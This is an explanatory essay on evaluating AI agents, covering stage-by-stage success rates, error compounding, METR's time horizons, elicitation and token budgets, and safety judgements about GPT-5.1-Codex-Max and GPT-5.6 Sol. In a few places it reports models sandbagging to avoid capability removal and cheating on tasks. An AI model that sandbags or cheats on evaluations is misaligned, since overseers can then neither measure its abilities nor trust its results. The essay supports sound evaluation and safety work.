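Suppose an agent attempts the phone-number change 100 times. In 80 runs it adds the database column correctly, in 64 of those 80 it also gets the storage code right, in 51 of those 64 the interface, and in 41 of those 51 the web page. The stage rates are 80/100, 64/80, 51/64 and 41/51, and their product is the end-to-end success rate, 41/100, because the intermediate counts cancel. The stages don't have to be independent, as long as evaluators calculate each stage's rate only from the runs that passed all the earlier stages. However, every run must follow the same sequence of stages. Peng and colleagues point out that if an agent can take different routes, or recover from an early mistake, evaluators need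 a model of how runs move from one state to another.

### Three agents with the same score

Three imaginary agents attempt the phone-number change. The table gives each agent's success rate at each stage among the runs that reach it.

| Agent | Database column | Storage code | Interface | Web page | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable throughout | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 41.0% |
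| Fails only at the web page | 100% | 100% | 100% | 41% | 41.0% |
| Gets worse stage by stage | 95% | 85% | 75% | 68% | 41.2% |

If each of the three agents makes 100 runs, each has about an 8% chance of passing exactly 41. The likelihood ratios are therefore almost exactly 1, and an evaluator who sees 41 passes learns almost nothing about which agent produced them.

The agents need different repairs. For the agent that succeeds 80% of the time at every stage, perfecting any single stage raises the whole-task success rate only to 51%. Improving every stage would help more, for example by checking the result of each stage and retrying when the check fails. If the checks were accurate and retries also succeeded 80% of the time, each stage would succeed 96% of the time and the whole task 85%.

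That would be mostly wasted effort on the agent that fails only at the web page, since perfecting that fourth stage alone would take it to 100%. For the agent that gets worse stage by stage, perfecting the web page would raise its success rate to 61%, and perfecting the database column would raise it to only 43%. Stopping the decline would help more, because an agent that held its initial 95% through all four stages would finish 81% of its runs.

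Stage rates show where runs fail but not why. The agent whose success rate declines in later stages may find interfaces and web pages harder than databases, in which case it needs better tools or training for that work. Or the stages may be equally hard in themselves, but the agent's own transcript and earlier mistakes make the later ones harder. In that case, shortening the transcript or repairing the code between stages may help. Peng and colleagues call the first possibility harder local work and the second history dependence. Telling them apart requires a comparison, such as Jin and colleagues' test of the same bugs in officially repaired code and in code the agent had already changed.

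### When evidence settles a claim

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives an exact criterion for when benchmark evidence is enough to settle a decision. Let E(s) be the evidence that a benchmark records about a case s, and let D(s) be the correct decision about that case. The evidence is enough exactly when D(s) = φ(E(s)) for some function φ, which means that any two possible cases with the same evidence call for the same decision. A single pair of cases that violates this condition shows that the evidence is missing something.

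One example comes from Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests on chemical compounds. Seven of the tests served as the benchmark, and the decision depended on the result of an eighth, called SR-p53. Of the groups of compounds with identical results on the seven tests, 97.9% contained both possible results on the eighth.

If the evidence is not enough to settle a decision, no statistic computed from it, such as an average, a ranking or a confidence score, can settle it either. Anyone with the evidence could compute the statistic, so if the statistic were enough, the evidence would be too. Only new information can help, such as another measurement or a justified assumption that excludes some of the cases.

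Mansouri and Arai apply the criterion to deployment decisions, such as whether to use a model or advance a material. Their paper doesn't apply it to the causes of failure, but it can be extended to them by letting D(s) stand for the cause instead of the decision. The three agents have the same 41% success rate but fail for different reasons, so the rate doesn't identify the cause. Running each agent a thousand more times would measure the rate more precisely, but it still wouldn't identify the cause. Recording the stage at which each run stopped would distinguish the three agents, but it wouldn't show whether the declining agent declines because the work gets harder or because of its own history.

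The criterion is demanding because a single counterexample, however improbable, defeats a claim. Evaluators have to meet this criterion if they claim that a score shows the cause of a failure. If they claim only that the score suggests a cause, they have to show that the score would have been less likely under other causes.

### Error compounding

Error compounding is the fall in whole-task success that comes only from more stages having to succeed. In the simplest case, an agent passes every stage with the same probability p, its failures are independent, and it can't recover from them. It then completes a task of n stages with probability pⁿ.

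An agent that succeeds at each stage 95% of the time completes 77% of five-stage tasks, 60% of ten-stage tasks, 36% of twenty-stage tasks and 13% of forty-stage tasks. Its success rate falls steeply with task length even though it is as good at the fortieth stage as at the first. The success rate would also fall if the agent had a special weakness on long tasks, such as forgetting its instructions after an hour, or if longer tasks contained harder stages. A fall alone is therefore no evidence of a special weakness on long tasks.

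If an agent completes each stage of a task with probability p, its success rate drops below s at about log(s)/log(p) stages, rounded up. For s = 50%, that is 14 stages at 95% reliability per stage, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate per stage to a tenth makes the manageable length about ten times as long. A steady reduction in ordinary errors would therefore produce rapid growth in the length of task that agents can complete, even if they gained no new skill at long tasks.

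Peng and colleagues treat pⁿ as a null model, a simple prediction that another explanation must improve on. They don't expect agents to follow it exactly. Their horizon residual starts from a prediction of this kind.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known curve of success against task length is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it should complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert takes. METR hires professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

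METR stresses that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained and checkable by a program. The people it times are new to each task, so their times are closer to those of a recent hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

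Estimates for the strongest models are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that many of them have guessed human times, and that the best models had nearly exhausted the suite. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours.

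The human times also add uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, accounted for the failed human attempts that METR's averages leave out, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, the time it takes the best horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

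METR's newest update, published on 20 November 2026, is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. In one new task, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

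None of these figures was designed to identify a cause of failure, and METR's definition doesn't mention one. However, METR's original announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), did offer an explanation for its data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, and said this made sense because agents often seemed to have more trouble carrying out many steps in succession than getting any one of them right. This could mean that small errors compound over many steps, or that agents have a separate difficulty with sequences. The curve doesn't support the second reading, since compounding alone would also make success fall with length.

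The time a task takes a human is also a poor measure of how many stages it has. Peng and colleagues note that two tasks of the same duration can differ in how many stages they have, how strongly the stages depend on one another and how hard each is for an agent. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. METR's time horizon is therefore more informative about connected work, but its longer tasks probably differ from its shorter ones in more than their number of stages.

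OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in its own researchers' work in October, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate varied much more by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The lower rate on longer tasks may therefore partly reflect other differences between the tasks, such as the kind of work involved.

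Error compounding can account for the drop from 46% to 35%. Suppose a longer task is like two shorter tasks of the same kind joined together, and the agent's reliability doesn't change. If the agent had a 46% chance of passing each shorter task, it would pass 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, of the longer ones. If it always passed 46% of the shorter tasks and always failed the rest, its success rate on longer tasks would still be 46%. A mix of easier and harder tasks would give a rate in between, so any rate from 21% to 46% is compatible with an agent that has no particular trouble with length.

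### Patterns across many tasks

One good objection to the argument is that evaluators usually have results on many tasks rather than a single number, and the pattern of results can rule out some explanations. In the OpenAI example, a success rate of 10% on the longer tasks would have counted against constant reliability.

METR's data do rule out one explanation, that agents fail at a constant rate per hour of human work, whatever the task. If they did, the 50% horizon would be log(0.5)/log(0.8), or about 3.1, times as long as the 80% horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the ratio is roughly four to ten. Repeated runs also count against a constant rate. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes passed all six attempts on around a third of the tasks and failed all six on around another third. If each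 run had been an independent coin toss, the agent would have passed all six attempts on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes humans, without assuming that the relationship is linear on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, and the relationship is close to linear elsewhere. The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a constant error rate per minute, under which an agent that passes half of all 30-minute tasks would pass about 95% of 2-minute tasks.

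These patterns rule out the simplest version of compounding, in which the time a task takes a human stands for its number of stages and every stage is equally hard. Compounding could still occur within each task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same results. The patterns also don't show what makes the hard tasks hard. Agents being confused by their own earlier output would explain the patterns just as well, if some tasks produce more confusing output than others.

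Patterns in results can also suggest the wrong cause. Peng and colleagues describe a study of 20 very large software tasks in which none of the 71 runs that compressed their transcripts partway through succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have destroyed information that the agents needed, or runs that were already going badly may have lasted long enough to need it. To find out, evaluators would have to compare otherwise identical runs with and without compression. The original argument applies only to the success rate alone. With more kinds of results, evaluators can distinguish more cases, as Mansouri and Arai's criterion would suggest.

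### Background knowledge

Evaluators also know something about an agent before they see its score. If engineers have watched it add database columns hundreds of times without a mistake, they don't need to seriously consider that it fails at adding columns.

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing a result equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If an engineer thinks a weak web-page stage is three times as likely as equal weakness across all stages, and both explanations predict a 41% success rate, the likelihood ratio is one and the odds after the test are still three to one. Favouring the web-page explanation may be reasonable, but the support for it comes from the engineer's earlier experience, not the benchmark.

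Background knowledge can also make the score informative. If the engineers know that this agent never fails at the first three stages, a whole-task rate of 41% means that it passes the web page in 41% of runs. Mansouri and Arai found a similar effect in a simulation where the right decision depended on a quantity the benchmark didn't measure. A cautious procedure could settle 16.1% of cases from the benchmark evidence alone. When they added a correct rule linking that quantity to the measured one, the procedure could settle 97.0% of cases with no wrong decisions.

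The rule in the simulation was true by construction, but knowledge about agents is often second-hand. An agent that never fails at database columns as a standalone task may fail at them within a larger job, and a new model or scaffold may no longer behave in a way that engineers relied on. An evaluator who bases a diagnosis on such knowledge should state it, because the diagnosis is only as reliable as that assumption.

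### What success reveals about the parts

A whole-task success rate is a lower bound on the success rate of every stage. The whole-task rate is P = r₁ × r₂ × ... × rₙ, where each r is the success rate at one stage among the runs that reach it. No r can exceed 1, so P can't be larger than any single r. A high P therefore narrows the range of possible stage rates more than a low P does.

If an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs on a four-stage task, it must pass each stage in at least 90% of the runs that reach it. If it succeeds in only 10%, any single stage's pass rate could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. At least one of the four rates must be 57% or lower, since four rates above 57% would multiply to more than 10%, but the success rate doesn't show which. The result of a single run has the same limit, because it shows that a successful run passed every stage but not where a failed run went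 wrong.

The bound applies to the true success rate, so an evaluator with 41 passes in 100 runs should start from the lower end of the 95% interval, about 32%. It also applies only to runs that reach the stage. Those runs may be on easier projects, so the agent could do worse at the same stage if it started there on a project of average difficulty.

Most importantly, the success rate is a lower bound for each stage only if a run can't pass without completing that stage. An agent can pass by installing a published fix without finding the bug, so an agent with a 90% success rate might be unable to find bugs at all. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If an agent passed 50 of 100 runs on such tasks and 8 of those passes were illegitimate, at most 42 runs completed every stage. The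 lower bound for each stage would then be 42% instead of 50%, and lower still if the reviewers had missed any shortcuts.

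## Whether failing a test shows that an agent cannot do the task

An agent's success rate on a test gives only a lower bound on what it can do. Safety arguments often treat a low rate as an upper bound. For example, a developer may argue that a model is not dangerous because it failed a test of breaking into a computer network.

Failing a test is evidence that an agent cannot do the task only if an agent that can do it would probably have passed. If an able agent would pass 80% of runs and an agent without the ability would pass none, the agent without the ability is five times as likely to fail a given run. If the test is broken so that both agents always fail, even repeated failures give no evidence about ability.

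For an able agent to be likely to pass, seven conditions have to hold:

- The task is solvable.
- The test environment works.
- Limits on time, computation and output don't stop the agent early.
- The scaffold suits the model and the task.
- Evaluators have made a serious effort to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation.
- The model tries to pass.
- The agent gets enough runs.

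### Failures with other causes

Anthropic advises engineers that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. It recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove that the task can be solved. Some tasks in METR's time-horizon suite told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one, so agents that followed the instructions failed.

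Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team that runs the leaderboard, reports that the model scored 78% with a different scaffold, Claude Code. The score rose to 95% after the team corrected the grading of eight tasks by hand and dropped a ninth, which needed a dataset no longer online. Changing the scaffold therefore added 36 points, and correcting faults in the benchmark added another 17. The team had missed the grading faults when it built the benchmark because the best agents then scored only about 20%.

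The environment can also cause failures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a setup for Terminal-Bench 2.0 that stopped any run as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance. Infrastructure errors caused up to 6% of tasks to fail, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut the errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but it didn't measurably raise the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. A crash therefore doesn't show whether the agent could have passed. Removing the limits raised the success rate by 6 points over the strictest setting, partly because agents could then use approaches that need a lot of memory.

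An agent can fail every attempt at a task it is able to do if its budget is too small. Evaluators often limit tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), discusses a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

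Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow:

| Benchmark | Usual limit | New limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
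| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as a success if any of its submitted answers was correct. This is a generous way to estimate everyday performance, but it suits the question of whether a model can solve a problem at all.

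A budget that was large enough for one generation of models may be too small for the next. AISI found that extra tokens rarely improved results on its security tasks until late 2025, but that newer models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Output limits can also matter, and were one issue in a 2025 dispute over whether reasoning models fail at puzzles. After the maintainers of Terminal-Bench gave every task in version 4.0 an eight-hour limit, most of the remaining errors were refusals and runs where the model exceeded its maximum output length.

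The large scaffold effects that Kapoor and colleagues found also occur with newer models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on a set of general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart when runs affected by a software defect were excluded, and 14 points apart when those runs counted as failures. One scaffold also had different tools, and all the models ran with reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

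Elicitation covers the choice of scaffold, prompting, tools and further training. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between a model's performance in a basic test and its performance with better tools and scaffolding. The elicitation effort behind published scores is often uneven. According to Starace, METR's time-horizon paper describes two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold tuning for two models and lighter work on the others, and treats the resulting figures as reasonable lower bounds.

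A model may also fail because it refuses a task or sandbags, meaning that it underperforms on purpose. In tests before GPT-5's release, Apollo Research found that the model sometimes sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed.

Chance matters most when an agent succeeds rarely. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. An agent that succeeds in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row. At 95% confidence, five straight failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, and lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 straight failures. For a dangerous ability, even a 3% success rate may matter, because an attacker can keep trying.

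### Sorting failures

METR (2024) asks evaluators to read every unsuccessful run and sort the failures into three groups. Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task. They include refusals, software bugs, and cases where the agent submits unchecked work with plenty of its budget left. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent may run out of tokens because it checks every step, but checking less would cause mistakes on other tasks.

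Evaluators first improve the agent on a separate set of practice tasks. On the test tasks, they remove each spurious failure by rerunning the task after a fix, by correcting the problem and letting the agent continue, or by counting the run as a success. They do not correct real failures. They can treat tradeoffs as spurious, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and accept any that remain. A third party can then check how the evaluators classified the failures against the run records.

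A failure that METR classes as "real" may come from the model's limits or from the lack of a scaffold that would take a lot of work to build, so it does not prove that the agent cannot do the task. Evaluators who sort failures into real and spurious are predicting which ones moderate effort would remove. METR acknowledges that mistakes can push the estimate in either direction. For example, evaluators who wrongly call a failure spurious credit the agent with an ability it lacks. When METR published the guidance, it had not tested the categories experimentally and described its recommendations as reasoned guesses.

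AISI raises the budget in steps and checks whether the success rate is still rising, which avoids having to judge each run. If the rate is still rising, the score is only a lower bound. If it has stopped rising at a low level, the failures are better evidence of inability. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on The Last Ones within the tested range, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. But they warn that a plateau may reflect the scaffold or the way a test divides its budget.

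Some evaluations are not meant to measure the most an agent can do. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens on some security tests, although it acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. Without the limit, the latest models would pass so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The low limit makes models easier to compare, but a failure under it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

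### Failed tests in two safety judgements

In November 2025, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on earlier models. The dangers it considered were AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and AI that can obtain resources, keep them and evade shutdown without human help. METR started from the model's 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, projected past growth forward, and estimated that OpenAI's models would reach at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It rounded this up to a limit of 20 hours, which it considered too low for either danger.

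METR documented checks on all seven conditions, though some were weak:

| Condition | What METR did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable task | Read failed runs and removed seven faulty tasks | Horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Working environment | Collected its results after OpenAI warned of a possible bug in the version it had supplied | Size of the bug's effect not reported |
| Budget | Allowed 32 million tokens per run | Only modest gains beyond 5 million |
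| Scaffold | Tried OpenAI's Codex and a simple scaffold that summarises the transcript | Both seemed worse, though on a different set of tasks |
| Elicitation | Asked OpenAI about methods and tools that greatly improve performance | OpenAI said it had shared them, which METR didn't verify |
| Trying | Examined 81 run records that included the model's reasoning | No sign of sandbagging in a small sample |
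| Enough runs | Calculated an interval for the horizon | 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |

METR also found 14 runs in which the model had cheated, and counted them as failures. Counting them as successes and removing the faulty tasks would raise the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. But scaling the April projection by the same factor would give about 26 hours, above the 20-hour limit. Counting every cheating run as a success is an extreme assumption. Removing the faulty tasks alone would leave the projection at about 17 hours, below the limit, so the conclusion holds after that correction but depends on how METR treated cheating.

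The scoring of cheating runs mattered far more in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so a run marked as a failure for cheating is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

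METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based that judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In both cases OpenAI had to approve the published report, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

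Some developers' safety frameworks also include commitments about elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that commits the developer to fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), along with prompting and tools chosen to strengthen the ability under test. The framework adds that this effort should reflect the resources of people who might misuse the model. The review scored the commitment at 75% because the framework doesn't specify those resources or how much computation the fine-tuning would use.

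### Deciding without a diagnosis

A safety decision doesn't always require knowing why an agent fails. Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know whether anyone is likely to get it to do something dangerous. Release may be justified if skilled evaluators try hard to raise the score and it stays well below the dangerous level, even with a margin added for what others might achieve. This is true whether the agent fails because of poor planning or poor memory.

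The argument works only if the evaluators' effort is a good guide to what others could do. In its guidance, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. It also proposes that, later, another team try to beat the score and evaluators compare their projection with how agents actually perform.

The margin should reflect how far scores have moved in the past. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon of leading models on security tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven. METR's 20-hour limit was also about seven times its measured horizon, but that margin had to cover six months of progress too. Less of it had to cover extra tokens, because METR's budget was already large. Even a margin of 30 points above Claude Opus 4.5's first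 score on CORE-Bench Hard would have been too small, because Claude Code exceeded it within about a week.

Evaluators still have to rule out impossible tasks and sandbagging, because either could keep the score low however much they improve the scaffold, and a margin based on that score would be too small. The test must also be able to measure abilities near the dangerous level, which METR's suite couldn't reliably do for GPT-5.6 Sol.

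A judgement of this kind also holds only for a limited time. METR limited its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its successors to six months and assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. New tools or larger budgets could also overturn a judgement about a model already in use, even if the model doesn't change.

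## Comparing success on a long task with success on its parts

An agent that does well on each part of a job separately may still rarely finish the whole job. Error compounding lowers its success rate, and earlier work may also make later work harder, for instance by leaving faulty code behind. Peng and colleagues propose a way to test whether compounding alone explains the failures. Evaluators measure the agent's success rate on each part, calculate how often it should finish the whole job if the parts are no harder in sequence, and compare this prediction with how often it does finish.

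### Predicting the whole from the parts

Evaluators first divide the task into stages, each with its own pass condition. In software, the stages might be finding the bug, changing the data model, updating the interface and passing the final tests. Counting steps would be a poor way to define the stages, because one command can change hundreds of files, while a hard search for a bug can take many steps without changing any.

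They then declare a checkpoint for each stage, the point the agent starts from when it attempts that stage alone. They specify the state of the files, how much of the earlier conversation the model receives, what the agent is told about the stage's goal, and the budget.

The same model in the same scaffold attempts each stage many times from its checkpoint. The share of runs that pass stage i is qᵢ, an estimate of the agent's chance of passing that stage when all the earlier ones are complete. For a task with n stages, the predicted success rate Q is:

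Q = q₁ × q₂ × ... × qₙ

If an agent passes the two stages of a task 90% and 80% of the time, its predicted success rate, Q, is 72%. The agent then attempts the whole task from the beginning, and P is the share of those runs that succeed. Peng and colleagues want evaluators to calculate Q before they measure P, which stops them from choosing stages or checkpoints to fit the result.

When a benchmark contains several tasks, evaluators should multiply the stage success rates within each task and then average the predictions across tasks. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks of four stages each. The agent always passes each stage of one task and passes each stage of the other 60% of the time. Its average stage rate is 80%, which gives a prediction of 41% when multiplied across four stages. But the agent finishes the easy task every time and the hard one 13% of the time, so the correct prediction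 is the average of those two rates, 56%.

Multiplying the average success rates of the steps can also overestimate success on the whole task. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of agents that work out value-added tax, reports that success on a whole case is higher than the product when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower when errors are spread over different cases or when passing work between steps introduces new errors.

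The product of the stage success rates suits tasks with a single path through the stages. If the checkpoints come from separate clean states that might never occur together in a real run, evaluators must also assume that the stages are compatible and independent. Tasks with several routes or retries need a simulation instead.

### The horizon residual

The horizon residual, written Γ, is the natural logarithm of predicted success divided by observed success:

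Γ = ln(Q / P)

Peng and colleagues illustrate the residual with an agent that has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. Compounding alone would give it a success rate of 0.8⁴, or about 41%, for completing all four. If it does so in only 10% of runs, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41, which means it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted.

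A positive residual means the agent does worse on the whole task than its stage results predict. Old tool output may distract it, it may lose track of the goal, or its earlier changes may interfere with later ones. A residual near zero means the prediction matches the result as far as the data can show, though harmful and helpful effects of the earlier work could be cancelling each other out. A negative residual means the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it learns the code as it goes or repairs its own mistakes later.

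If the evaluators can also check each stage during the whole-task runs, they can split the residual into stages. Let rᵢ be the success rate at stage i among whole-task runs that passed all the earlier stages. Then:

Γ = ln(q₁ / r₁) + ln(q₂ / r₂) + ... + ln(qₙ / rₙ)

In the example of the four repairs, the terms might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The success rates in the whole-task runs would then be about 65%, 49%, 44% and 72%, compared with 80% from each checkpoint. Evaluators would investigate the third repair first because its success rate drops the most.

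However, an earlier stage may have caused the drop. In the phone-number example, suppose the agent's storage code saves phone numbers as integers, which removes any leading zeros. The storage stage passes because its tests use numbers without leading zeros. The web page then shows the wrong number and fails its tests. The web-page term in the residual would be large, although the agent made the mistake two stages earlier and the page's own code may be correct.

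### How many runs the comparison needs

For independent runs, the variance of the residual is approximately:

Var(Γ) ≈ (1 − q₁)/(m₁q₁) + ... + (1 − qₙ)/(mₙqₙ) + (1 − P)/(m₀P)

Here mᵢ is the number of runs from checkpoint i and m₀ is the number of whole-task runs. Suppose evaluators run the whole task and each of the four repairs 100 times. Each repair contributes 0.0025 to the variance and the whole task contributes 0.09, for a total of 0.10. The 95% interval for the residual is about 0.8 to 2.0, so the predicted success rate may be from two to nearly eight times the agent's actual rate.

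With 20 whole-task runs instead of 100, the interval would extend from about 0.1 to 2.7. Testing the separate repairs more often would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few whole-task successes. If no whole-task run succeeds, the residual has no finite value.

A prediction close to zero also makes the comparison useless. An agent that passes each of 20 stages half the time should finish the whole task about once in a million runs. If it fails every run, compounding alone would explain the result, and evaluators learn nothing about other causes.

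Peng and colleagues recommend estimating the interval by resampling complete tasks, because stage runs and whole-task runs on the same task aren't independent. They expect the formula to understate the uncertainty when runs are dependent, but it could also overstate it. The uncertainty grows if the stage estimates tend to be too high or too low together, and shrinks if they share errors with the whole-task estimate, because part of the error then cancels in the ratio.

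### How the checkpoint changes the result

The residual depends on what the agent starts with at each checkpoint. Suppose the repair agent succeeds 80% of the time when each repair starts with a new conversation, but 65% of the time when it also sees the transcript of the earlier repairs. The predicted success rate is 41% with new conversations and 18% with the transcripts. If the agent finishes 10% of whole-task runs, the residual is 1.41 in the first case and 0.58 in the second, although the whole-task runs are the same.

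The larger residual includes any harm the long transcript does, while the smaller one excludes it because the prediction already accounts for it. A company forecasting an agent's success may prefer checkpoints with realistic transcripts, but a researcher testing whether a long transcript does harm needs checkpoints without them.

Checkpoints can also reveal where each stage begins, which an agent doing the whole job has to work out. A positive residual could then mean that the agent is bad at dividing up the job, even if it is good at every repair. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest testing two versions of the task, one that states the goal of each stage and one that states only the overall goal.

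They also distinguish the amount of work in a task from how much its parts depend on one another. Renaming a hundred unrelated variables is a lot of work, but a mistake in one does not affect the next. The phone-number change has fewer stages, but each builds on the one before. They want benchmarks to include both kinds of task, matched so that the agent does about equally well on the stages of each when tested on them separately. A residual that appears only in the dependent tasks would then suggest that the links between stages cause it.

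### Bug fixes in a chain

Jin and colleagues collected much of the data this comparison needs, though they did not calculate a residual. They built chains of bugs from six existing benchmarks by putting bugs from the same project in date order. They kept sequences in which the official fixes changed some of the same files, functions or classes, then applied the fixes one after another to confirm that the tests passed. Of the 100 chains, 97 have three bugs, two have four and one has five. They left out chains of two because there would be little earlier work to build on.

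Agents solved 58.9% of individual bugs in the oracle condition but 36.5% in the sequential condition, where they build on their own earlier fixes. The share of chains in which they solved every bug fell less, from 20.0% to 17.0%.

Both results can hold because most of the extra failures occur in chains that the agent has already failed. Imagine an agent that solves 60% of bugs when it starts from correct code, but can't solve any bug in a chain after leaving one unfixed. It solves all three bugs in 21.6% (0.6³) of three-bug chains in either condition. Its success rate on single bugs is 60% in the oracle condition but averages 39% in the sequential condition, where it solves the first bug 60% of the time, the second 36% and the third 21.6%. These results are close to the real averages.

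GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern. The figures below are averages over the three scaffold settings. The single-bug rates cover the 97 chains of three, and the whole-chain rates cover all 100 chains.

| Condition | First bug | Second bug | Third bug | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% | 23.7% |
| Sequential | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% | 22.7% |
| Sequential, conversation kept | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% | 21.0% |

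In the oracle condition, GPT-5.5 did better on later bugs, so the later bugs were not inherently harder. In the sequential condition, it solved the third bug in 28.2% of chains. It solved the whole chain in most of these, which leaves only about 5% of chains in which it missed an earlier bug and still solved the third. It missed an earlier bug in at least 59% of chains, so its success rate on the third bug after a miss was about 10%. From the oracle state, it would solve the third bug in at least 59% of those same chains, even if every chain without a miss had an easy third bug.

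Part of the reason is that the tests for a later bug can depend on behaviour that an earlier fix should have added. In Amaranth, a Python project for designing hardware, GPT-5.5 made only some of the changes needed to fix the first bug. It then changed the right file for the second bug and broke nothing, but one of that bug's tests failed because the first fix was incomplete.

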